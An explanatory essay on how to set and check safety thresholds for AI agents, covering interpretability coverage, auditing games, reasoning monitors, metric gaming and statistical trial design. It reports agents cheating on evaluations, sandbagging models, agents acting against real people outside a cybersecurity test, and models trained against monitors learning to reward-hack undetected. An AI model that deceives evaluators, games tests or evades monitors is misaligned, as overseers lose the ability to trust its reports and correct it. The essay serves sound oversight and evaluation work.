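Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions in a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and the method explains 9,500. How many of the dangerous ones it explains depends on where the gaps fall:

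| Chance that a dangerous decision is unexplained | Dangerous decisions explained | Dangerous decisions unexplained | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (gaps are random) | 9.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 25% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 95% |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 95% |
| 100% (the dangerous decisions are the unusual ones) | 0 | 10 | 95% |

Every row has the same coverage score. Even the top row is optimistic, because it assumes that every explanation is correct and that reviewers recognise every danger. If 80% of the explanations are correct and reviewers recognise half of the dangers they could see, they find 3.8 of the ten dangers.

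Research on sparse autoencoders suggests that the gaps are not random. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines the activity that autoencoders fail to reproduce in three open models. A weighted sum of the model's own activations generally predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of these errors from token to token, which would be impossible if the errors were pure noise. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

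A larger autoencoder may not fill the gaps either. Engels and colleagues split the autoencoders' error into a part they could predict from the activations with a linear formula and a part they could not. In the middle layers, larger autoencoders had about as much unpredictable error as smaller ones when the number of active features per token was the same. They suspect that much of this error does not consist of features that a larger autoencoder would eventually learn.

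They used ordinary text and did not test whether dangerous decisions fall into the gaps. Their results undermine the assumption that the gaps are random but do not establish that the bottom row of the table is the right one.

Korznikov and colleagues give a reason to worry about rare events in particular. They made artificial data from 3,200 known features, the most common active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, nearly all of them common ones. A feature active once in 300,000 samples adds almost nothing to the total variance, so leaving it out barely lowers the score. If the agent's violations depend on a feature that rare, the company could have a high score and no description of that feature.

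The failure is not inevitable, since the best design recovered 99.9% of features when all were equally common. Real models more closely resemble the case where some features are more common than others, though nobody can measure their recovery rate.

### What coverage is good for

A low score is more informative than a high one, which proves little. If the company can explain only 20% of the agent's decisions, even by its own generous definition, its safety argument should not depend on explanations.

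Coverage also helps developers track changes over time, as long as they keep the measure fixed. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the reasoning that models write before answering. A language model scores whether a person could follow the reasoning and, as "coverage", whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A developer could use both scores to notice that a new training method has made the reasoning harder to follow. Emmons and colleagues say the scores should complement stress tests against models that try to evade monitoring.

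A breakdown by type of action can show where coverage is low. If the method explains 97% of file reads but only 40% of deletions, the researchers know to work on deletions next. The company can also send each unexplained decision to a person for approval. During the trial, this would mean 500 approvals a day, about one person's work at a minute each. After release, it would take about 1,000 people, so the company would have to block most of the unexplained actions or raise coverage first.

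Weighting decisions by their stakes makes the score itself more useful:

weighted coverage = total stakes of explained decisions / total stakes of all decisions

Suppose 9,900 of the agent's 10,000 decisions are file reads with a weight of 1, and 100 are deletions with a weight of 1,000. If the method explains 9,450 reads and 50 deletions, ordinary coverage is 95%, but weighted coverage is only 54%. The company cannot reach 95% weighted coverage without explaining most of the deletions. But it has to estimate the weights, and these estimates are as uncertain as its other estimates of harm. It will also give too little weight to any kind of decision whose danger nobody has recognised.

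### Testing auditors on planted problems

The company could measure how often a method helps people find a real problem, rather than how much the method explains. One way is to plant problems in copies of a model and count how many of the problems auditors find without knowing what to look for.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests of ability. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models. Jordan and Joseph report the score in their summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*.

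| Exercise | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | Three found the objective |
| Taylor and colleagues | One human team | Classified one model in five correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | AI investigator | Found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | AI investigator | 58.0% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, easiest group of models | AI investigator, average over all tools | 51.3% of runs |
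| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest group of models | AI investigator, average over all tools | 22.2% of runs |

A result of three out of four is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Sheshadri and colleagues have a much larger sample, with 16 runs for every combination of model and tool, but their scoring is lenient because the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. The investigator was also a small model, and a stronger one might find more.

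Sparse autoencoders, which offer explanations from inside the model, helped little overall. For one behaviour, a bias against regulating AI, they raised the investigator's success from one run in 16 to eight, but three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 runs on the same models. The best tool overall used a second language model to write varied text openings for the audited model to complete.

A detection rate has one great advantage over coverage: the company can use it to update its belief that the agent is unsafe. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden problem, the audit finds nothing, and the auditors never raise false alarms. The remaining chance depends on how many such problems the auditors normally find:

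| Share of hidden problems that auditors find | Chance of a hidden problem after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 22% | 8% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

In the earlier example, release was worthwhile only if the chance that the agent was unsafe fell below about 1%. An audit with a 95% detection rate would lower the chance that far, but none of the audits in these exercises would. No comparable calculation exists for 95% coverage, because nobody knows how much more often the method would explain a safe agent than an unsafe one.

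Auditors raise false alarms, so the company also has to test them on models with no planted problem. An investigator that must always make ten guesses will produce ten suspicions even about a harmless model. According to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, classifiers that read the models' internal activity worked fairly well in the sandbagging exercise until the opposing team gave some models odd but harmless habits as decoys, such as overusing double negatives. Training a model on a single correct example from a test restored its full ability every time, but it also improved honest models, so this method was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

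The main weakness of all these exercises is that a planted problem may be easier or harder to find than one that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues think theirs may be easier to find, because narrow training leaves a concentrated trace in the model. The AI Security Institute argues that its own may be harder to find. Its models sandbagged whenever a password was absent, whereas a model that really meant to deceive would probably have to reason about when to do so, and that reasoning might reveal the deception.

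How a problem is planted can strongly affect whether auditors find it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases, such as biases about race or age. The more readily a model stated its bias, the more often auditors with ordinary access found it (rank correlation 0.79). Tools that use the model's internals helped auditors find racial bias, but one of them made auditors less successful at finding age bias. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on one group of models, while on the hardest group no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A threshold of "auditors find 80% of planted problems" therefore means little unless the company specifies how the problems were planted.

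AI companies already publish findings from automated audits in their system cards, as *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) notes. Readers cannot work out a detection rate from these findings because they don't know how many problems the audit missed. The audits also use simulated settings that a model may recognise. The same paper reports that repeatedly criticising and revising the scenarios made them more realistic and reduced how often models mentioned being tested.

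### Monitors that read the agent's reasoning

A company can also measure how reliably a monitor spots misbehaviour from what the agent writes. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability by how accurately a monitor can predict a specific property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. They argue that the reasoning need not be a faithful record of the model's internal process, as long as the monitor can identify that property. Pachocki co-wrote the paper, and a measure of this kind is an obvious candidate for the monitoring milestone in his perplexity proposal.

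Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test, each of which supplies the right answer in a different way:

- In an intervention test, they change the agent's input, as in the earlier test with hints, and see whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the agent's behaviour.
- In a process test, they set a problem with only a few possible routes to the answer, such as one that requires a particular theorem, and see whether the monitor can find the route in the reasoning.
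- In an outcome test, they use tasks whose results reveal what the agent did. If an agent passes the tests for an impossible coding task, it must have cheated.

The score is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25. Simple accuracy would be misleading, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of 10,000 decisions with 10 dangerous ones. For the same decisions, the score gives:

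| Monitor | Dangerous decisions flagged (of 10) | Harmless decisions flagged (of 9,990) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags everything | 10 | 9,990 | 0 |
| Flags 90% of dangerous and 1% of harmless decisions | 9 | About 100 | 0.89 |
| Flags 99% of dangerous and 10% of harmless decisions | 9.9 | 999 | 0.89 |

The last two monitors have the same score, but the fourth creates ten times as much work for reviewers and misses a tenth as many dangerous decisions. A threshold should therefore state both rates separately.

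*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores monitors differently. For the successes a model achieved with an intervention, it divides the share that the monitor attributes to the intervention by the share that the intervention must have caused, and caps the result at 1. A monitor that flags everything gets a perfect score under this formula, so two companies could both report "monitorability" while measuring very different things.

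Guan and colleagues found most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Monitors given only the written reasoning did much better than those given only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Asking the agent follow-up questions helped further. The result also depends on the monitor's abilities, since one that cannot read French will miss evidence of misbehavior written in French. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI's announcement of the tests (2025), describes monitoring reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI has since released some of the test data and added results to the system cards of several models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, so other developers could report comparable figures.

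*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that monitoring can fail even on tasks too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning.

A more basic difficulty is that the agent must misbehave before anyone can measure whether the monitor detects it. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the same three kinds of test to a version of Google's Gemma that generates text by diffusion. The model did not misbehave in the one public outcome test, so that category has no result. Guan and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models become better aligned. They hope that tests on harmless properties, such as which theorem a model used, will indicate how well monitors would catch misbehaviour, and they find some correlation between the two in current models.

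To show with 95% confidence that its monitor catches at least 95% of violations, the company needs 59 violations, and the monitor has to catch every one. At the trial's pace, an agent that commits one violation in a million actions would take 16 years to commit that many, so the company would have to provoke or plant violations instead.

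## How can a threshold be passed without the system being safer?

The number a company compares with its threshold depends on both the agent and the measurement method. A company can therefore pass by improving the agent or by changing the method, and outsiders who see only the number can't tell which happened.

### What counts

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

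| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | — |

If a company had set a capability threshold at 50 hours, the model would be below it by the first method and above it by the other two. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the doubtful attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it is not a neutral compromise.

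A regulator can try to prevent such disputes by defining the event in law, as California did for self-driving cars. Until April 2026, companies testing these cars on its roads had to report every "disengagement". According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), this meant switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or the driver had to take over immediately for safety.

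Companies still had to decide which takeovers met that definition. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* describes a Cruise test driver who took control to avoid blocking a crosswalk. Cruise left the takeover out of its 2017 report, saying there had been no immediate danger and no system failure. For November 2016, the company had reported six "qualifying" disengagements in nearly 2,300 miles, or about one every 380 miles. A person involved in the testing said that four or five safety-related takeovers were normal in a few dozen miles, which would be about one every ten miles. That is one anonymous person's account, but a company could produce a gap that large just by interpreting "qualifying" narrowly.

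### Which unit

Whether a system passes a threshold can depend as much on the unit counted as on the definition of what is counted. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and found that some agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

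| Unit | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, if each run had 1,000 | 19 of 122,000 | 1 in 6,400 |
| All runs | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| Runs with Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Runs with GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| Runs with the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |

The figure of 1,000 actions per run is invented, but with it, these agents would pass as a group under a limit of one violation in 1,000 actions and fail under a limit of one run with a violation in every 20. Pooling the models is also misleading, because the combined rate of 8% is far below the rate for Mythos 5 and above the rate for most of the others.

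AISI says that the 19 actions belonged to a few connected lines of behaviour, mostly by one agent. Counting incidents instead of actions would therefore give a much smaller number. The runs were also not fully independent, since later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left online.

Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the open internet in this way, so a scorer who counts only breaches of constraints stated in the task, like the rule for command-line agents described earlier, might have found no violations in any of the 122 runs.

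### Which runs and which days

AISI also found that in some runs, a mistake in the task instructions had led the agent to treat the task as impossible without going beyond the intended scope. An evaluator could reasonably exclude those runs as an unfair test. But some agents also went beyond the scope when their instructions were correct, so excluding those runs would not remove every case.

Excluding days from a trial biases the result when reviewers look for a reason to exclude a day only after they find a violation. In the running example, an agent that breaks a constraint once in 100,000 actions averages three violations in the 30-day trial and has a 5% chance of passing. Suppose half of all days have a defensible reason for exclusion, such as an outage or a badly worded task. If reviewers look for a reason only on days with violations, the average number of violations left falls to 1.5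 and the chance of passing rises to 22%. If they exclude every day with such a reason, whether or not it had a violation, and extend the trial to 30 valid days, the chance stays at 5%.

Cruise's 2016 report listed only disengagements from what the company called planned tests. Jalopnik reports that Nissan did not count disengagements made to start or finish a drive, while the chipmaker Nvidia did. The company testing the agent faces a similar choice about whether to exclude violations from the first few days as part of a set-up period. Early violations may well come from faulty configuration, but customers will also have to configure the agent.

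### How many attempts

A system with a 5% chance of passing one trial has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is 0.40. The chance rises to 64% with 20 trials and 92% with 50, even though the system is no safer.

A company can get there sooner by restarting the 30-day count immediately after each violation. The agent above averages one violation every ten days, so most of its attempts end early. The expected wait for a clean month is:

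(e³ − 1) × 10 days ≈ 191 days

On average, the agent commits about 19 violations before its first month without one. The company could then truthfully announce 30 days without a violation, although the agent's violation rate is 37 times the tolerable rate.

Repeated attempts also make the coverage threshold easier to pass. If a method's true coverage is 93% and the company measures it on 100 randomly chosen actions, there is a 29% chance that the score will be 95% or higher. If the company draws ten such samples and reports the best one, the chance rises to 97%.

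Repeating a trial after fixing a fault is acceptable, because the second trial tests a different agent. But a company can describe almost any small change as a fix, and if the change did nothing, the calculation above applies in full.

### Who scores

Whether a threshold is passed can depend on who does the scoring. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test in which a model has to repair or extend real software and passes a task if its code passes hidden tests. A review that combined AI agents with a researcher's judgement found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while experienced software engineers found 249 (34.1%). If the rule had been to keep the benchmark only if no more than 30% of its tasks were broken, it would have passed the first review and failed the second.

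The two groups differed most over tests that checked too little, which let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. This flaw is the most worrying one for an advancement threshold because it makes a system look better than it is.

The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken ones. Some of the code that passed broken tasks may be good, because a test that rejects many correct solutions still accepts a few, but nobody can tell from the score how much.

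An audit can introduce its own bias if it covers only one kind of result. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), reviewers checked 138 of the test's 500 problems and found material flaws in 59.4% of those. They had chosen problems that an OpenAI model often failed, which is a sensible way to find tests that are too strict but a poor way to find ones that are too easy. The company could make the same mistake with its agent. Suppose the monitor raises four correct alarms and four false ones, and misses four violations. The raw count of eight alarms matches the true number of violations. If reviewers check only the alarms, they will remove the four false ones and report four violations, half the true number.

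Test drivers in effect score self-driving cars, because they decide when to take over. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that disengagement rates may fall as drivers come to trust a car, even if the car has not changed. A manager who approves an AI agent's actions may also stop objecting after a few weeks without problems.

It also matters who employs the scorer. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the company operating a system usually has both the most complete data about it and an interest in the result. They don't think this makes the company's own analysis invalid. For example, Waymo's mileage records made it possible to compare crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with human benchmarks, and public crash reports alone would not have been enough. Outside evaluators may also depend on the company.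 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI's approval of METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but that the public should not rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight.

### How hard testers push

A company can also pass by trying less hard to make the system fail. Suppose each attack on an agent independently has a 2% chance of succeeding, and the agent passes only if no attack succeeds. It has an 82% chance of passing if testers make ten attempts and a 13% chance if they make 100. A report that "no attack succeeded" therefore gives almost no information without the number of attempts and some account of the attackers' skill.

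AISI tests with internet access and with the developers' cyber-misuse filters switched off because it wants to know the most a model can do. All 19 actions took place on the live internet. On a closed network, the same agents could not have taken them, and AISI might have recorded 122 clean runs.

Hard testing can also make a system look less safe than it is. AISI cautions that its settings partly enabled the behaviour and that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. METR likewise believes that its prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

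### How the choices add up

Several small choices together can turn a bad record into a perfect one. In this invented example, the monitor logs ten violations during the agent's trial:

| Rule | Violations removed | Violations left |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything in the log | 0 | 10 |
| Ignore temporary files outside the allowed directory | 3 | 7 |
| Count repeated breaches within a task once | 2 | 5 |
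| Leave out two days with a server outage | 2 | 3 |
| Start on day 4, after set-up | 1 | 2 |
| Let a reviewer overrule the monitor in unclear cases | 2 | 0 |

A reasonable person could defend each rule in the table. But if rules like these excluded 80% of violations from the count on average, an agent with a 5% chance of passing when every violation is counted would instead have a 55% chance.

### When the measure becomes the target

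Even if the counting method stays the same, a measure can lose its meaning when people, or a training process, change the system to suit it. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The usual modern version of Goodhart's law, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

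Some English hospitals gamed a waiting-time target. In the 2000s, the government required emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of patients (later 95%) within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described in 2006 how some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some patients waited in ambulances outside until the department was confident of meeting the limit, because the clock started only when they came in. Despite this gaming, waiting times fell, and later economic research linked the target to fewer deaths.

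With AI systems, the pressure on the measure can come from choosing among candidates, from training, or from restricting what the system does.

**Selection.** A company may build many versions of its agent and release one that passes. If every version breaks a constraint once in 100,000 actions, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 passes, even though it is no safer than the others. If the versions differ, selection can work well. Suppose half of them have that rate and the other half have a safe rate of one in 10 million, which gives each safe version a 97% chance of passing. About 95% of the versions that pass will then be safe. But if only one version in 100 is safe, just 16% of those that pass will be. Passing the same threshold can therefore be good evidence of safety at one company and poor evidence at another, depending on how many bad versions each tried.

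**Training on the test.** A model may have seen the test's answers during training. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, worth 6.2 percentage points, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning contained information about a later release of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation after its second audit. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

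**Training on the scorer.** A developer can penalise a model during training whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving. This is meant to stop the misbehaviour, but the model may instead learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tried such penalties on a small model, using programming tasks where it could get a high reward without solving the problem. With straightforward monitors, most training runs still ended with the model gaming the reward.

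A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. The researchers compared the real monitors with artificial ones that made errors at random. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy. An invented example may help explain why. Suppose violations come in ten equally common kinds, and a monitor always catches nine of them and never the tenth. It catches 90% of violations before training, but none afterward if training leaves the model committing only the tenth kind. A monitor with a 90% chance of catching each violation, whatever its kind, would still catch about 90% of them after training.

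Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found that a perfect monitor score can accompany almost any behaviour. They trained a small model on programming tasks in three runs that differed only in their random starting point, and used tests kept out of training to measure how often it cheated. The median monitor score was zero in every run, meaning no sign of the suspicious pattern, but the model cheated in 9%, 13% and 93% of its answers. A threshold based on the median score would have passed all three.

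Three runs of one small model can't show how common this is, and training against a monitor does not always fail. Wong and colleagues used what they had learned to design better monitors for two other tasks, and some of these kept misbehaviour no higher than it was before training. Their results are a reason to distrust a monitor's score after training against it, but not to abandon such training.

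METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If a future model showed much less bad behaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to evade detection. Similarly, if the company has used the monitor's verdicts in training, a falling violation count could mean either that the model behaves better or that it has learned to evade the monitor.

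A company can pass a threshold by limiting the system to easier work, where it meets fewer situations in which it could break a rule. Suppose one action in 100 is risky, as in the earlier example. An agent that breaks a constraint in one of every 1,000 risky actions then passes the trial 5% of the time. If only one action in 1,000 is risky, the same agent passes 74% of the time.

California's self-driving car reports encouraged companies to make their results look better without making their cars safer. In Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says that to look good he would drive many easy freeway miles in California and do his real testing elsewhere. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that the reports left out tests on private roads, in other states and in simulation. The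 department warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

TechNode (2020) reported that Baidu had taken first place from Waymo with six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from one in about 8,300 miles to one in 49,000. The companies also drove on different roads and counted disengagements differently. South China Morning Post's *Did Baidu really do better than Google's Waymo in California's self-driving report?* noted that each company decided for itself when a driver should take over, and that the rate depended heavily on where the cars drove.

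The rules that replaced these reports do include an advancement threshold. An ordinary car must complete 50,000 miles with a test driver before the company can get a permit for driverless testing. A heavy truck must complete 500,000 miles, at least 100,000 of them in California. Completing the distance is weak evidence of safety. A car 100 times as deadly as the average human driver would have about a 95% chance of covering 50,000 miles without killing anyone, and the company can choose easy routes. The department also reviews a description of the company's safety case and its operating data.

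Narrowing a system's use makes it safer if the restriction stays in place after release. If the agent will never have permission to delete files, a trial without deletions is a fair test.

### Deliberate and honest choices

Some distortions are deliberate, such as restarting a trial until it succeeds or giving the agent easy work for the month that counts. Others need no bad intent. SWE-bench problems came from public software that many developers train on, so a model could learn the answers without anyone planning it. The test driver who grows to trust the car isn't trying to improve the company's figures. Zhou and Tao made an honest mistake with one monitor, which worked when they checked it beforehand, but during training they read it at a different point in the model's output. Its score was close to zero from the start, even though the model ended up cheating in more than 95% of its answers.

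Many cases lie in between. Cruise had an argument for leaving out the crosswalk takeover, but the published facts don't show whether it would have read the rule the same way if doing so had made its record look worse. Developers who penalise a model for what a monitor catches usually want it to behave better, but the penalty may improve only its score.

Some problems clearly should be excluded from a test, and keeping them can also let the wrong system through. OpenAI's reviewers found about 82 flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified. If no model could solve these without having seen the answers, the highest possible score for a model that hadn't seen them would be 83.6%. Only models that had seen some of the answers could then pass a threshold of 85%.

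Counting every intervention can also discourage caution. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that the state dropped disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The old figures mixed system failures with precautionary takeovers, so a company could improve its record by telling drivers to wait longer before intervening. Companies now report only takeovers prompted by a failure that stops the system from driving reliably. Industry had asked for this change, which would greatly reduce its reporting, but the department's reason is still good. The agent's developer could similarly argue that stopping to ask a person for permission should not count as a violation, because if it did, the easiest way to pass would be to build an agent that doesn't ask.

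## How can a threshold be written so that a pass carries information?

The company can fix its first threshold, "no violations in 30 days", one element at a time. The fixes below start from the tolerable rate derived earlier, 2.7 violations in 10 million actions, which corresponds to one severe incident in ten years.

### Exposure and a confidence bound

The company should first replace the 30 days with a number of actions, since an agent that does little work can easily finish a clean month. It should then replace the raw count with a 95% upper confidence bound on the rate, and pass the agent only if that bound is below the tolerable rate p. An agent with a clean record needs about 3/p actions to pass.

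A longer trial can achieve the same confidence and still allow a few violations. If an agent with violation rate p takes n actions, it commits np violations on average. Writing μ for np, the probability that it commits c or fewer is approximately:

P(c or fewer) = e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + … + μᶜ/c!)

Setting this to 5% and solving for μ gives the exposure needed:

| Violations allowed | Exposure needed | Actions for the agent | Chance that a safe agent passes (1 in 10 million) | Chance that a very safe agent passes (1 in 100 million) |
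|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/p | 11 million | 33% | 90% |
| 1 | 4.74/p | 17 million | 48% | 99% |
| 2 | 6.30/p | 23 million | 60% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 7.75/p | 28 million | 69% | Over 99.9% |

An agent exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time in every row. The longer trials are better both at stopping agents above the limit and at passing agents below it. An agent with a violation rate twice the limit passes the trial that allows no violations about one time in 400, and the one that allows three about one time in 7,000.

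At the trial's pace, 28 million actions would take one agent nearly eight years, but a hundred copies could do them in 29 days.

Allowing a few violations makes sense when each does little harm and the company can handle the exposure. A single misjudged temporary file then doesn't decide the result, and reviewers feel less pressure to explain away the first violation. Allowing none is better when a single violation could be disastrous or would cast doubt on the rest of the record. For example, if the agent switches off its monitor once in 28 million actions, nobody knows what it did afterwards.

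Because violations cluster within tasks, the company should count tasks instead of actions. At 50 actions per task, the agent will carry out 73 million tasks a year after release. If each affected task contains one violation, the company can tolerate 1,000 affected tasks a year, and the three-violation trial needs about 566,000 tasks. The limit must be lower if affected tasks contain more violations on average. With two per affected task, the company can tolerate only 500 affected tasks a year, and the trial has to be twice as long.

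### Severity

The rule also has to grade violations by severity. In the earlier example, the company could tolerate ten forbidden deletions a year, or 2.7 per billion actions. An ordinary trial would need 1.1 billion actions without a forbidden deletion to show that the rate is that low, which would take a hundred copies of the system three years.

The company can shorten the testing by focusing on situations in which deletions happen. If these make up one in 1,000 actions, they will arise 3.65 million times a year, and the tolerable rate of forbidden deletions within them is 2.7 in a million. The agent then has to complete about 1.1 million simulated situations of this kind without a forbidden deletion. If reliable backups cut the share of deletions that do severe harm from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the company can tolerate 1,000 forbidden deletions a year, and about 11,000 situations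 without one are enough.

The agent should have to meet the limit for each grade separately. A points system that adds the grades together would let a good record on temporary files offset a deletion. Separate limits block more agents that are safe, but they do not increase the risk of a false pass, since an agent that is unsafe on either grade still has at most a 5% chance of passing that grade's test.

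### A frozen version and a withheld test

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a procedure for deciding whether a business can rely on an agent. They test the agent together with its oversight policy, the rule for when a person steps in. The procedure has three phases:

1. The agent works through a set of representative cases, and evaluators score each result by criteria written in advance.
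2. Using only some of these cases, the developers choose the cheapest oversight policy that appears to meet a target, such as 76% of cases handled correctly.
3. They freeze the policy and evaluate it on cases that played no part in the choice. The system qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its success rate reaches the target.

With 400 held-out cases, for instance, the system would need to succeed on about 80% to establish with 95% confidence that its true success rate is at least 76%. If it falls short, the developers must use a new held-out set to test it after any change to the policy.

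In the simplest policy, the system accepts an answer if the agent's stated confidence is high enough and otherwise sends the case to a person. If c is the share of cases accepted, a the success rate among them and h the success rate of the reviewed cases, then:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Suppose two agents each get 800 of 1,000 cases right, and each sends its 300 least confident answers to reviewers, who resolve 90% of them correctly. The first agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong, so 150 of its 200 errors are among the 300. The second agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so only 60 of its errors are. After review, the first agent's total rises to 920 correct cases and the second's to 830.

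Chatrath and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they tested 16 agent systems on 750 medical-record audits. In a typical audit, the agent had to determine whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%.

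If nobody has measured the reviewers' success rate, the result depends on an assumed rate. READY therefore includes a calculation of the lowest rate at which the system would still qualify. In the invented example, ignoring sampling error, the first system reaches 90% reliability if reviewers resolve at least 83% of their cases. The second cannot reach it even with perfect reviewers. Reviewers for the agent on trial may handle 500 requests a day carefully but approve them with little scrutiny when there are many more, so the frozen policy should include a maximum workload for each reviewer.

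A target of 76% is very far from 2.7 violations in 10 million actions, and 750 cases could not establish a rate that low. READY allows but does not require a separate limit on severe failures. Its main contribution to the agent's rule is to strictly separate the cases used to adjust a system from those used to judge it.

That separation is more convincing if the developer never sees the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google cannot see the outside evaluator's prompts. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by governments. A withheld test loses value as the developer learns something about it from each result, so the evaluator should replace the test after every failed attempt.

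### Every attempt on the record

The company should register each attempt before it starts and publish the result, including attempts that it abandons. Publication alone doesn't lower the chance that an unsafe agent eventually gets through, so later attempts should also face a stricter test. One way is to halve the permitted chance of a false pass each time:

| Attempt | Permitted chance of a false pass | Actions needed, with three violations allowed |
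|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 28.3 million |
| Second | 2.5% | 32.0 million |
| Third | 1.25% | 35.6 million |

These chances add up to less than 10%, however many times the company tries. A company that has really fixed a fault has to do only about 13% more work on its second attempt.

### Stopping at a good moment

People will check the log every day, which becomes a problem when what they see affects how long the trial lasts. Suppose the company plans for 11 million clean actions but sees a violation. It extends the trial to 17 million actions, where one violation is allowed, then to 23 million after a second and to 28 million after a third. Under any one of these plans alone, an agent whose violation rate is at the limit would pass 5% of the time, but extending the trial after each violation raises that chance to about 11%. If the company could keep extending the trial forever, such an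 agent would be certain to pass eventually.

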